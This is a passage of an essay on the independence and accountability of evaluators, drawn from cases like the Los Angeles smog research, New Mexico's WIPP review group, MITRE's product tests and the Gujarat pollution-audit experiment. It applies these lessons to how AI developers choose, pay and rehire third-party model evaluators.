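Transluce's policy has three weaknesses. It doesn't define "significant," whereas the defense centers set a $15,000 threshold. It has no automatic recusal for people who recently left a developer or are talking to one about a job. Automatic recusal also applies only to people "carrying out" an evaluation, while people overseeing one need only report their conflicts. Transluce could still choose to recuse an overseer, but IDA's policy failed because nobody chose to recuse Blair, who was an overseer.

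Recusal can't address donors' holdings because donors don't work on the evaluation, so either the donor must sell the shares or the evaluator must disclose them. Bak-Coleman criticizes AEF-1 for letting donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed. Evaluators could ask each large donor whether they or their family hold a substantial stake in a developer, and publish the answer with the developer's name. They would not need to publish anyone's net worth.

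### How many people a ban would exclude

The main argument against stricter rules is the shortage of people outside AI companies who can evaluate frontier models. Banning everyone with a tie could leave evaluators with independent staff who don't know what to look for. One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at the funder Longview Philanthropy.

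The argument is strong against a ban on hiring people from developers, but weaker against barring them from evaluating their former employers. Suppose an evaluator has 30 researchers, 12 of whom left one of four developers within the past four years, three from each. A hiring ban would remove all 12, or 40 percent of its researchers, while barring them from evaluating their former employers would remove three, or 10 percent, from an evaluation of any one of those developers.

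That 10 percent would include the people who know the most about the company, including where it keeps its records and which safety tests its engineers consider useless. An AI evaluator could let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI works, have other people write the conclusions, and tell readers it did so, much like the medical panels that let such members speak but not vote. Even this might be difficult for a very small evaluator. If three of its six researchers came from the same company, it should probably let another evaluator assess that company.

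The shortage of experts doesn't justify letting an evaluation organization's staff keep shares in the companies they evaluate, because selling the shares doesn't reduce their expertise. Selling shares in a private company may be expensive or slow, but the organization can assign the employee to evaluate another developer until the sale is complete.

Conflicts over future jobs are harder to manage. AI companies can pay far more than a nonprofit, and a ban on joining a developer for two years after evaluating it might discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators. A narrower rule would be much less of a deterrent. It would bar evaluators from discussing jobs with a company while they are evaluating it, and anyone who wanted to start such talks would have to leave the evaluation first. Evaluators could still hope for an offer after the report comes out. A six-month wait before joining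 the company would reduce that temptation, and an evaluation organization could try the wait on its most sensitive assessments before applying it to all of them.

At a small evaluator, the director often decides whether doubtful cases count as conflicts of interest. But the director may have worked at a developer, be married to someone who works at one, or have raised money from a developer's employees. The board should decide cases involving the director, and trustees with the same tie should not take part.

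## Evaluators paid by the party they judge

If OpenAI pays an organization to assess it, replacing an evaluator who owns OpenAI shares does little good. Everyone else on the staff also has a conflict of interest, because they all have an interest in keeping OpenAI as a client. Financial auditors and credit rating agencies are normally paid by the parties they judge, and so are many contract laboratories.

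A company that commissions its own evaluation usually pays the evaluator, selects it, and later decides whether to rehire it. But different parties can hold these three powers. Suppose a city makes every restaurant pay a fixed fee for a yearly health inspection but picks the inspectors itself. Although the restaurant pays, the inspector has little reason to overlook violations, because neither the fee nor next year's work depends on the findings. If the restaurant can select the inspector, it can look for one known to be lenient. If it can also decide whether to rehire the inspector, even a strict one has a reason to keep quiet about violations.

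### Stanford Research Institute and Los Angeles smog

On December 11, 1946, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page article that blamed a local refinery for the city's smog. That afternoon, oil executives organized a group that became known as the Smoke and Fumes Committee. In 1947 the committee hired the new Stanford Research Institute (SRI) to run its smog research, according to Inside Climate News' *For Oil Industry, Clean Air Fight Was Dress Rehearsal for Climate Denial* and *Smoke and Fumes*, a report by the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group.

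The companies had more influence over SRI than an ordinary client would. Three-quarters of its early research went to oil and gas interests, according to *Smoke and Fumes*. W. L. Stewart Jr., a senior executive at Union Oil, chaired the committee in its early years and served on SRI's board. A 1952 booklet about SRI began by stating that the institute's prime responsibility was "to serve Industry."

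The oil companies had a fair reason to want their own research. Los Angeles officials had first blamed sulfur dioxide, and refineries spent millions reducing it, but the smog stayed. Some of SRI's work was also useful outside the industry. It hosted the first national symposium on air pollution with three California universities in 1949, and its researchers edited a handbook on the subject that SRI says is still in use.

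Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at Caltech, found the real cause of smog, which forms when nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons from refineries and car exhaust react in sunlight. Part of his evidence came from the recognizable damage smog did to crops, such as silvering the underside of spinach leaves. In a 1950 article quoted in Caltech's *Fifty Years of Clearing the Skies*, he wrote that about fifty compounds that might have been in the air did not cause this damage, but the products of ozone reacting with certain hydrocarbons did.

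An SRI scientist gave a talk at Caltech and said that Haagen-Smit, who was in the audience, had made a serious mistake. An SRI paper argued that many substances caused smog, not just hydrocarbons. DeSmog's *Revealed* (2024) reports that the oil companies' western trade association used SRI's research to claim that nobody had positively identified the substances responsible, and argued for delaying regulation.

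Harold Johnston, who taught chemistry at Stanford University, had also criticized Haagen-Smit's theory, so SRI hired him as a consultant to disprove it. "I rapidly concluded that Haagen-Smit was a genius!" he recalled in an oral history. According to *Smoke and Fumes*, SRI then postponed his presentation to its board and ended his consultancy, but Inside Climate News reports that the contract lapsed. In 1954 the committee's executive secretary published a history of the industry's smog research. It left out Johnston's conclusion and stated that SRI had found apparent errors in Haagen-Smit's theory.

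The account of how SRI treated Johnston seems to depend largely on his own memories from years later. His scientific contribution is better established. *Harold S. Johnston* (Somorjai, 2016), a National Academy of Sciences memoir, credits him with recognizing early that Haagen-Smit was right. In 1952, Johnston proposed the type of chemical reaction that explained how the smog formed, an explanation scientists now take for granted.

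The industry paid for Johnston's work, and SRI selected him because he seemed likely to give the answer the industry wanted. Neither fact changed his conclusion. He also had a university job, so losing the contract did not end his career or keep him from publishing. An SRI employee who agreed with Haagen-Smit would have been in a weaker position.

Rehiring can bias a group of evaluators even if every one of them is honest. Suppose a company uses 16 evaluators, eight of whom tend to be strict and eight lenient. Each year it keeps the lenient ones and replaces the strict ones with new evaluators, half of whom turn out to be lenient. It will have 12 lenient evaluators after one year, 14 after two and 15 after three. Nearly all the reports it receives will then be favorable, even though no evaluator has changed a report to please the company.

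### Other laboratories with industry money

Other industry-funded researchers confirmed Haagen-Smit's theory. In 1955 the industry-backed Air Pollution Foundation asked Arnold Miller, a chemist from Illinois, to settle the dispute. He visited Haagen-Smit's laboratory and SRI's, which were five miles apart and did not exchange information. SRI had failed to reproduce Haagen-Smit's results despite its excellent equipment. Miller copied Haagen-Smit's method closely and succeeded. The Franklin Institute, a contract laboratory that also worked for the oil companies' committee, confirmed the theory in 1956 with a 30-foot spectrometer.

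These results show that industry-funded research doesn't always reach the conclusion the industry prefers. Poor technique could also explain SRI's failure, since Miller succeeded by following the original method more closely. But SRI's clients had little reason to ask it to try again.

By then, though, the oil industry's preferred answer was changing. In 1955 an official of the western oil companies' association acknowledged that smog involved the industry's product, but argued that vehicles released more than ten times as many hydrocarbons as refineries and other industrial sources. Confirming Haagen-Smit's chemistry did refiners less harm once they could blame carmakers for the emissions. The Air Pollution Foundation (1961) concluded that vehicle exhaust was the only remaining cause of Los Angeles smog, and wrote that it had helped convince legislators that California needed a law to control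 exhaust.

### The Environmental Evaluation Group in New Mexico

In the 1970s the Energy Department planned to bury radioactive waste from nuclear weapons production at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in salt beds 655 meters under southeastern New Mexico. In 1978 the state set up the Environmental Evaluation Group to review the project with money from the department. The department did not select the group's staff, control which issues it studied or approve its reports in advance, according to the Southwest Research and Information Center, an environmental organization. The group published about 90 technical reports and gave them away.

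In *Twenty Years of Independent Scientific Oversight of WIPP*, Neill and Chaturvedi described what the group had achieved. Both worked for the group, so they had reason to be generous, but many of their examples are specific changes to the project.

In 1981 the department considered the site adequately studied, but the group recommended drilling deeper in a hole near the planned repository. The drillers hit pressurized brine about 85 meters below the bottom of the old hole. Such brine could carry radioactive material upward if someone later drilled through the repository. The department moved the repository two kilometers south on the group's recommendation. The brine appears to extend under the new location too, but the rock there is less disturbed.

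In 1986 the group reported that the rectangular container planned for transporting the waste lacked the required second layer of containment. The department argued for several years that adding one would mean smaller loads, more trips, more traffic deaths and higher costs. It eventually switched to a cylindrical container that held 42 drums instead of 36 and cost less to build.

The department also wanted to put waste underground for experiments before showing that the site met the long-term safety standards. It dropped the idea in October 1993 after the group and other reviewers urged it to. Yet the group had expressed confidence in the site in its 1983 evaluation, while asking for more studies.

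The group relied on legal pressure as well as persuasion. New Mexico's attorney general had sued the department, and the 1981 settlement required the department to carry out studies the group had recommended. A consultant the department hired directly could have made the same recommendations, but would not have had a state government ready to enforce them.

The group also had some legal protection. Under another 1981 agreement, the department had to "assist the State in obtaining the resources necessary" for an independent review. Congress later gave the group a basis in federal law through section 1433 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1989 (Channell, 2002). But a promise to help the state obtain money is weaker than a promise to pay a fixed amount every year.

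In April 2004 the department threatened to cut off the group's money, citing fiscal mismanagement, according to an advocacy organization's notice, *DOE Threatens to Cut Funding for Independent WIPP Oversight Group*. The Las Vegas Sun's *Officials point to cuts in New Mexico's funding* (2004) reported on April 27 that the cuts would force the group to close by the end of the month. Nevada officials, who were fighting a plan to store more dangerous waste at Yucca Mountain, cited the closure as a reason not to drop their opposition in exchange for federal benefits.

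The accusation of mismanagement may have been true. The department may also have thought the site needed less review after five years of operation. Retaliation for the group's unwelcome findings is possible too, but the department had stronger reasons to retaliate in the 1980s and early 1990s. An outside audit of the group's accounts before the cut would have made the department's explanation easier to judge.

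The group's record is good evidence that an evaluator can spend more than twenty years criticizing the agency that pays it, if that agency doesn't choose its staff or control its reports. The closure shows that the department still had much of the power a client gets from deciding whether to rehire an evaluator. It could not replace the group with a friendlier one, but it could stop paying and leave the state to find the money.

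### MITRE's tests of security products

MITRE, the nonprofit that runs several federal research centers, also tests commercial software that detects intruders on a company's computers. It imitates real attacks and records which steps each product detects. Vendors take part voluntarily, and Techzine counted 30 of them in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the MITRE Evaluations test in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) called Microsoft's decision particularly surprising because the company had used its ranking in the test to promote its product.

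The companies gave similar reasons. In *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, Selvaraj (2025) explained that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its own security program and new products. SentinelOne (2025) also wanted to put its product and engineering work first, and Palo Alto Networks cited its engineering and testing priorities. According to SecurityWeek, the vendors found that taking part required a lot of resources.

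This explanation is believable because a vendor has to assign skilled engineers to a test that may not bring in new customers. Palo Alto Networks had also detected 100 percent of the attack techniques in the previous two rounds, so it was not avoiding the test because of a bad score. However, a company with a perfect score can only match it or do worse, and it can keep advertising the old result while its competitors take the new test.

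The advertised scores were not always reliable either. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that a vendor claiming 100 percent had probably shown only the results that helped it, used settings unrealistic for an office, or treated the test as a competition. Comparing all the major products in one test gives buyers some protection against this, but by 2025 they could no longer compare Microsoft and CrowdStrike this way because only CrowdStrike had taken part.

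The vendors' power came from deciding whether to return, and they would have had it even if the government had paid for every test. That power gives MITRE an incentive to please them. MITRE could sensibly win vendors back by reducing the engineering time the tests require, but it could also make the attacks easier to detect, which would make the results less useful. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* described many changes to the 2025 round, but there is no sign that MITRE made it easier.

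### The Gujarat experiment

These cases are hard to compare because the evaluators did different work for different clients. A randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives much better evidence. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years to change how auditors were chosen and paid (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

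Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories that might pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor was supposed to visit three times, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest auditor's certification.

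Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

The researchers began with 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly assigned half to a new system. After removing plants that turned out not to need audits, they had 473, of which 233 were in the new system and 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

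- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

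Near the end of the second year, the researchers also re-checked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. The auditors had placed 73 percent of the plants just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, while the re-checks found only 19 percent there.

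Plants knew when the auditor was coming, but cleaning up on the day of the audit doesn't seem to explain the auditors' readings. Cleanups would probably have produced some very low readings, and the auditors reported fewer of those than the re-checkers did. Inventing a number slightly below the limit was cheaper than measuring and unlikely to attract attention.

Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the standard. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

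In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firms, readings for plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show that the plant met the standard. Better auditors therefore did not explain the improvement, because the same firms told the truth more often when a plant could not choose, pay or dismiss them and someone might check their work.

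Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limited the influence of the highest readings.

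The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings that met the legal limit barely changed. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, and it had some plants' electricity disconnected.

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, but warned that the figures were far from definitive.

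### What the experiment could not separate

The experiment's main limitation is that it can't show which change mattered most. For every plant in the new system, it removed the plant's control over payment, selection and rehiring, and also added re-checks and higher fees. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

The evidence for some individual parts of the new system is weaker. Auditors in that system reported sharply higher pollution when accuracy bonuses began in the second year, which suggests that the bonuses helped, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms in the old system seemed to report more accurately after a surprise re-check of one of their clients, perhaps because they realized it could happen again.

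Duflo and colleagues gave good reasons to expect the parts to depend on each other. An auditor who was paid a higher fee but never re-checked could keep the extra money and still invent the numbers. Re-checks would be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements.

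The old system's three-year limit stopped plants from rehiring the same auditor indefinitely, but false reports were still common. An auditor who had to leave one textile mill could look for work at the mill next door, where a reputation for leniency would be an advantage. Forcing companies to change evaluators therefore does little if they can choose the replacement.

Gujarat later adopted a version that separates paying auditors from choosing them. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* says the state's rules from January 2015 provide for random assignment of auditors, a fee set in advance and re-checks by academic experts. The plants pay the fixed fee, but software assigns the auditors so that neither the plants nor the regulator can choose them, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment.

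| Arrangement | Who paid | Who chose the evaluator | Who controlled further work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRI's smog research | Oil companies | Oil companies | Oil companies |
| New Mexico's evaluation group | Energy Department | The state | Energy Department, through its funding |
| Gujarat's old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, for up to three years in a row |
| Gujarat experiment | A central pool | Random assignment | Random assignment |
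| Gujarat's rules since 2015 | The plant, at a fixed fee | Random assignment | Random assignment |

The 2015 rules suggest that officials were more concerned about how auditors were selected than about who paid them. Officials may also have found it easier to charge the plants than to raise public money. In the experiment, auditors were paid from a central pool, so the 80 percent reduction in false reports may not carry over to the 2015 rules. Plants could still bribe auditors under those rules, as they could in the experiment.

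The evidence suggests that letting the judged party choose and rehire its evaluator does more harm than payment alone. The New Mexico group criticized the department that funded it, and Johnston rejected the theory his client wanted. Payment does more harm when the amount depends on the findings, when the payer can stop paying at any time, or when the fee is too low to cover the work.

### AI developers that hire their own evaluators

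Johnson (2026) writes in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that AI evaluators "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them." A developer that pays Apollo Research to test a model has usually chosen Apollo and will decide whether to hire it again. Apollo did advise Anthropic against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, but a less established evaluator that needed its next contract might not have.

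METR takes no money from frontier developers, but the developers still decide whether to let it evaluate them and whether to invite it back. If selection and rehiring cause most of the harm, refusing developers' money solves the smaller part of the problem. Refusing it also means the evaluator has to get donors or taxpayers to pay for work that benefits a very rich company.

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law setting standards for "independent verification organizations," which would employ AI evaluators, and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend whether developers should have to accept embedded evaluators and whether the state should define what counts as an adequate audit.

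Standards and a registry could keep out incompetent evaluators, but Gujarat's auditors were also certified, and many filed false reports. If developers can pick any evaluator from a registry, they will still have a reason to pick a lenient one, and evaluators will have a reason to become known as lenient. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

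The comparison with Gujarat has limits. Dozens of audit firms there measured the same few pollutants at hundreds of similar plants. There are only a few frontier AI developers and not many more evaluators capable of testing their models, and those evaluators specialize in different risks. Assigning them completely at random could send a biologist to test a model's hacking ability. Gujarat's audit reports also went to a regulator that rarely read them carefully, whereas other researchers study METR's public reports closely. An AI evaluator that invented results would risk its reputation, so subtle leniency is more likely than fabrication.

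Developers also have a reasonable case for choosing their own evaluators. It protects their secrets and saves time, because an evaluator that returns every year doesn't have to relearn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues recognized a similar problem with financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books, and suggested assigning them for longer than a year.

A long fixed term would keep most of this benefit and reduce the pressure to please the client. Suppose a developer needs its models tested for hacking ability every year, at a cost of $2 million a year. An outside body, such as the proposed clearinghouse for assigning evaluators, draws one name from those qualified for that testing. The developer puts $6 million into a separate account at the start, and the evaluator receives $2 million a year for three years, whatever it finds. The developer could reject the first name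 for a specific reason, such as the evaluator's ties to a competitor, but could not keep rejecting names until it got one it liked.

Setting the fee in advance would also protect the developer, because an evaluator that could negotiate its price after the assignment might demand more money for a gentler report. But the fee has to cover the work. If thorough testing costs $2 million and the developer pays $1 million, the evaluator may run only the cheap tests and skip those in which a model spends days trying to break into a network.

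The New Mexico case shows why the money should be set aside before the work starts. The Energy Department had promised to help the state find the resources for its review, but the group still had to close within weeks of the threat to cut its funding. An AI evaluator with three years of fees in a separate account could finish its work even if the developer no longer wanted the evaluation.

None of these terms would help if developers could refuse evaluation. Microsoft could skip the 2025 round, so it did not need to choose a friendlier tester or argue about the fee. A developer that expected a strict evaluator could do the same until a law, an insurer or a large customer required it to take part. The drop in pollution in Gujarat also depended on a regulator that could punish the worst plants. More truthful reports about AI models may change little if nobody can delay a dangerous release.

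## Checking the evaluator's own work

An evaluator with secure funding, full access and no conflicts of interest can still be wrong. A company that gives bad advice risks losing its customers to a competitor, but a federal research center holds its contract for up to five years without competing for it, and sponsors also assign it nearly all its projects without competition. Consulting firms have complained for decades that the centers therefore escape any real test of quality. The firms want the work for themselves, but their complaint may still be valid.

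Competition would be an imperfect test because it shows which bidder a customer prefers, and Gujarat's factories could prefer auditors who made up their readings. GAO's *Federally Funded R&D Centers* (1996) repeated the agency's view that open competition could assure the Defense Department it had picked the most effective source, but would fundamentally change a center's relationship with its sponsor.

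The government has relied on substitutes instead: audits, a review every five years, spending ceilings and the threat of ending a center's FFRDC status.

### Independence, competence and accountability

An evaluator can be independent enough to report its findings freely and competent enough to usually be right, but it is accountable only if it answers to someone who can discover its mistakes.

The engineers who moved from Space Technology Laboratories to Aerospace in 1960 became more independent but knew no more about missiles than before. A retired judge with no ties to the AI industry would be very independent but wouldn't know how to test whether a model can design a pathogen. The experts behind the 1950 bombing study were competent and willing to contradict the Air Force, but the report was secret, so hardly anyone could check it. Gujarat's pollution auditors were nominally accountable,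 but they were neither independent nor reliable.

An evaluator's competence can even make it less independent. The Pentagon chose the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) to study the 1991 Gulf War mainly because it employed a retired rear admiral. He had headed the planning staff at the command that fought the war, so he knew where to find the important issues. The Department of Defense Inspector General pointed out that nobody had considered how his former job might affect the study's conclusions.

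### The audit of 229 projects

That study was one of 229 projects, together worth $293.8 million, that the Inspector General examined after a House committee asked for an audit in 1991. The auditors sent each sponsor a questionnaire asking why it had used a research center, and judged the answers insufficient for 223 projects. Centers had won the other six in competitions, which federal rules generally forbid them to enter.

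Sponsors could give several reasons for one project. These were the most common:

| Sponsor's reason | Projects | Auditors' objection |
|---|---|---|
| The center had unique expertise | 181 | No sponsor identified skills that only the center had |
| Using the center was easier and quicker | 70 | Convenience should not decide who gets the work |
| The center was independent and objective | 53 | Contract terms could hold other contractors to similar restrictions |
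| The center was cheaper or more effective | 50 | Sponsors had no adequate evidence |
| The center had access to sensitive data | 45 | Contract terms or more government staff could solve this |

The auditors' finding that 97 percent of the work they sampled lacked a good reason can't be extended to all the centers' work. They chose the projects by judgment, partly because some looked suitable for other contractors, and the sample covered only about a tenth of the centers' funding for those two years. They found that sponsors could not show the uncompeted work was cheaper or better. They did not grade the studies or find that the work was expensive or bad.

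The Pentagon's research director called the auditors' standards extreme and unreasonable, and argued that quick responses and familiarity with the sponsor were among the main reasons for having centers. This is a fair defense of any single assignment, but over twenty years it becomes circular, because the center knows the most about the work as a result of having always done it.

The Air Force Materiel Command was the only sponsor that had compared the centers' costs with those of its own staff. It found that a year of one person's work cost about $31,000 more at Aerospace and $25,700 more at MITRE's defense center than with Air Force civilians.

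In 1991 the command proposed replacing 500 contractor staff, including some from the centers, with civil servants, and expected to save $17.9 million a year. In a limited trial, one location received 3,300 applications for 167 jobs. Officials told GAO that the new staff were doing well and saving money, but government-wide job cuts kept the trial from expanding. The trial weakens the old argument that the government can't recruit such people, at least for the jobs it covered.

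### Management fees

The Inspector General also examined the $46.9 million in management fees that the Defense Department paid its centers on top of their costs for fiscal 1992. The auditors concluded that the accounting for $43 million of those fees was wrong.

Most of that, about $31.4 million, had paid for the centers' own research, which the auditors thought belonged under overhead. They thought the department should not have paid the other $11.6 million at all. The auditors relied on the centers' own figures for how they spent the fees and did not check them against the original records.

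Other audits found spending that was harder to defend. Defense Department contract auditors judged that only 11 percent of the fee spending they reviewed at MITRE for fiscal 1993 was ordinary and necessary. MITRE had used fees for lavish entertainment and officers' personal expenses. At Aerospace, executive salary costs rose 78 percent in three years, as the number of executives grew from 22 to 32 and their average pay rose from $125,000 to about $153,000.

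These audits made the centers more accountable for money, but checking expenses such as costly dinners doesn't show whether MITRE's advice on a radar was right. The Inspector General also wanted to stop centers from using fees to pay for contingencies. That would have saved taxpayers money but made it harder for a center to build a reserve.

### The sponsor's review

Before renewing a center's agreement, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center and how efficient and effective the center has been. The head of the agency then decides whether to renew the agreement.

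In 1993 the Inspector General found that sponsors had judged efficiency and effectiveness by personal opinion and had not formally surveyed the market for alternatives. The Pentagon responded by asking for better documentation and giving its research director a say in renewals. By 1996 the reviews were much more extensive but still didn't include formal market surveys.

By 2019, sponsors measured the quality of the five study centers' work through questionnaires filled in by the offices that had ordered it, according to a GAO review that year. The Air Force asked those offices to rate the value of RAND's projects from 1 to 10, and the Army's reviewers reported "overwhelmingly positive" answers about RAND's Arroyo Center.

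Questionnaires can identify a center whose work is late or irrelevant. They are much worse at detecting capture, since a sponsor that has captured its center will probably rate it highly. Respondents may also not know for years whether the center's advice was right.

The reviews also used success stories. The Air Force's 2015 review described 28 of the 207 projects RAND had completed for it over five years, and an official told GAO that RAND had collected the examples itself. One was a study of aircraft maintenance that the Air Force credited with helping to save up to $300 million a year. Even if that figure is right, 28 favorable examples reveal little about the other 179 projects.

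In 2019 the Defense Department did not track whether it had adopted the study centers' recommendations. RAND had started tracking this for its Air Force work in 2015. Officials warned that a useful study may simply lay out options. Adoption would also be an incomplete measure because a sponsor can adopt bad advice and reject good advice. GAO looked closely at only 22 projects and did not choose them to be representative.

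The Defense Science Board's 1976 review strongly endorsed the Pentagon's use of its centers. The Pentagon's research director, whose office managed the spending Congress allowed the centers, had asked for the review. At least one panel member, a vice president of Lockheed's missile company, was not an ally of the centers. But much of the panel's evidence came from the centers and their sponsors, or from earlier reviews. The panel cited the centers' staff having more advanced degrees than the staff of military laboratories as evidence of quality, and it treated the centers' backlog of requests as evidence of need.

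The panel's criticisms are more convincing than its praise, because the panel had little reason to invent them. It saw "some trends toward technical stagnation" at every center, though it did not think them serious. It also found IDA, the Center for Naval Analyses and ANSER hard to distinguish from their sponsors, which is worrying because sponsors pay them for a different perspective.

### Ceilings and the loss of status

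From 2013 to 2017, Congress's ceiling on the defense centers' work was 5,750 staff years, of which the study centers could use at most 1,125. A ceiling encourages officials to save the centers for important work, but it doesn't distinguish good centers from bad ones.

Losing FFRDC status is a weaker threat than it sounds. About 60 defense centers have lost it, most by the mid-1970s, but the loss usually didn't close them, and the known reasons usually had little to do with wrong advice. For example, the Army ended the status of the Institute for Advanced Technology at the University of Texas in October 1993, after three and a half years, because it had reconsidered what research it needed for its electric gun program.

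Sponsors can impose a more practical penalty by keeping the center and replacing the organization that runs it, as the Navy did twice at the Center for Naval Analyses. This is the closest thing to competition that a center normally faces, so its operator has a strong incentive to avoid being replaced.

One example is Sandia National Laboratories, an Energy Department FFRDC that works on nuclear weapons. In August 2015 the Justice Department announced that the lab's operator, a Lockheed Martin subsidiary called Sandia Corporation, would pay about $4.8 million to settle allegations that it had used federal money to lobby Congress and federal officials to extend its contract without competition. The settlement did not establish that the corporation had broken the law.

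The allegations did not concern the quality of Sandia's research. They show that even when a center has no product to sell, its operator may want to keep the contract. Any organization has that interest, but here the operator allegedly used government money to campaign against the government considering anyone else. The Energy Department later opened the contract to competition, and a Honeywell subsidiary took over the laboratory in 2017.

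### The launch failures of 1998 and 1999

Rocket launches test an evaluator's work better than questionnaires do, because people can see whether a rocket reaches orbit. Between August 1998 and May 1999, three military missions on Titan IV rockets and two commercial launches of the new Delta III failed. The U.S. Air Force's *Titan 4 failures blamed on engineering, workmanship* (1999) put the government's losses at nearly $3 billion.

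The president asked for an explanation, and retired General Larry Welch led a Broad Area Review of how the government launched satellites. The review recommended more engineering support, clearer accountability and more government oversight. Aerospace supplied a study of past failures, although the process under review included its own checking.

*Mission Assurance*, a 2008 article by Pawlikowski, gives the most direct account of the review's conclusions about checking. Pawlikowski was an Air Force general and deputy director of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites and is one of Aerospace's clients. The reviewers criticized how the Pentagon had changed the checks on rockets during its purchasing reforms of the early 1990s. They recommended returning to earlier methods, including independent reviews.

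The Defense Science Board/Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Acquisition of National Security Space Programs* (2003) describes a wider change in the 1990s, when the government handed much of the responsibility for space systems to industry. It also replaced "oversight" with "insight," which gave officials less authority over the contractors' work. Cost replaced mission success as the main concern.

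This is reasonable evidence that weaker checking contributed to the failures, but it is much weaker evidence about Aerospace, because Pawlikowski doesn't claim that anyone had reduced Aerospace's part in the checks. A reduction is plausible, since funding for all the defense centers fell by almost 26 percent after inflation between 1990 and 1995, but we can't tell from that figure how many Aerospace engineers were working on the Titan IV.

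There were other possible causes. Lockheed Martin, which built the Titan IV, appointed a panel led by Thomas Young, a former president of Martin Marietta. According to the Los Angeles Times (1999), Young said the panel had found too much emphasis on cutting costs, a loss of experienced staff, and problems with suppliers and accountability. Young also chaired the 2003 task force, so the two reports' agreement about cost is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had led them.

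After the review, the government strengthened its checks and launches went well. A RAND-supported panel reported in 2006 that the new Atlas V and Delta IV rockets had flown 14 successful missions between them, though one had a correctable problem. This success can't be confidently credited to the checks, because the rockets, the contracts and the people in charge had also changed. Reforms also tend to follow unusually bad years, so an ordinary year would have looked like an improvement even without any changes.

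There were also too few launches to show whether reliability had changed. The Air Force put the historical reliability of its launches at 94 to 95 percent. If each launch has a 95 percent chance of success, 14 in a row will succeed about 49 percent of the time, so the new rockets could easily have achieved their early record without any improvement in reliability. At the same rate, a run of 20 launches would include three or more failures about one time in 13.

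The start of the reform is hard to date too. Lewis, Hastings and colleagues (2019) point out in *Acquisition Reform Regimes on Their Own Terms* that almost no program begins, develops and enters service under a single set of purchasing rules. A rocket that failed in 1999 might have had a design from the 1980s and a workforce shaped by the cuts of the 1990s.

Aerospace's claim of 71 successful launches in a row needs similar care. *Space Launch Vehicle Reliability* (Chang, 2001), an article from the company's magazine, mentions a Titan IV that failed in 1993. Either the streak ended before that launch or the company did not count it.

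Individual faults are better evidence than launch totals. Pawlikowski describes an engine bearing that failed several tests. Aerospace's engineers concluded that a change to a weaker material was the probable cause and that low pressure in a gearbox had contributed. The Air Force then screened other engines and replaced bearings where necessary. The case shows that Aerospace's engineers were competent and useful, but the tests had already revealed that something was wrong. The value of the independent check would be clearer from a list of serious faults that Aerospace found after both the manufacturer and the Air Force had approved the hardware.

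### A track record for AI evaluators

Such a list would suit AI evaluators too, because their mistakes are usually less obvious than a rocket explosion. If an evaluator reports that a model can't help an amateur make a pathogen, and nobody makes one, the evaluator may have been right, or the model could have helped but no user tried. A warning can be just as hard to judge. If the developer fixes the problem, the predicted harm never happens, and critics may conclude that the evaluator exaggerated.

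Replication can catch errors in running and scoring a test. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same Meta model and compared their methods. A second team can't replicate most confidential evaluations, including METR's at Anthropic, without the developer's permission. Agreement between teams is also weaker evidence when they use the same questions or come from the same small group of experts.

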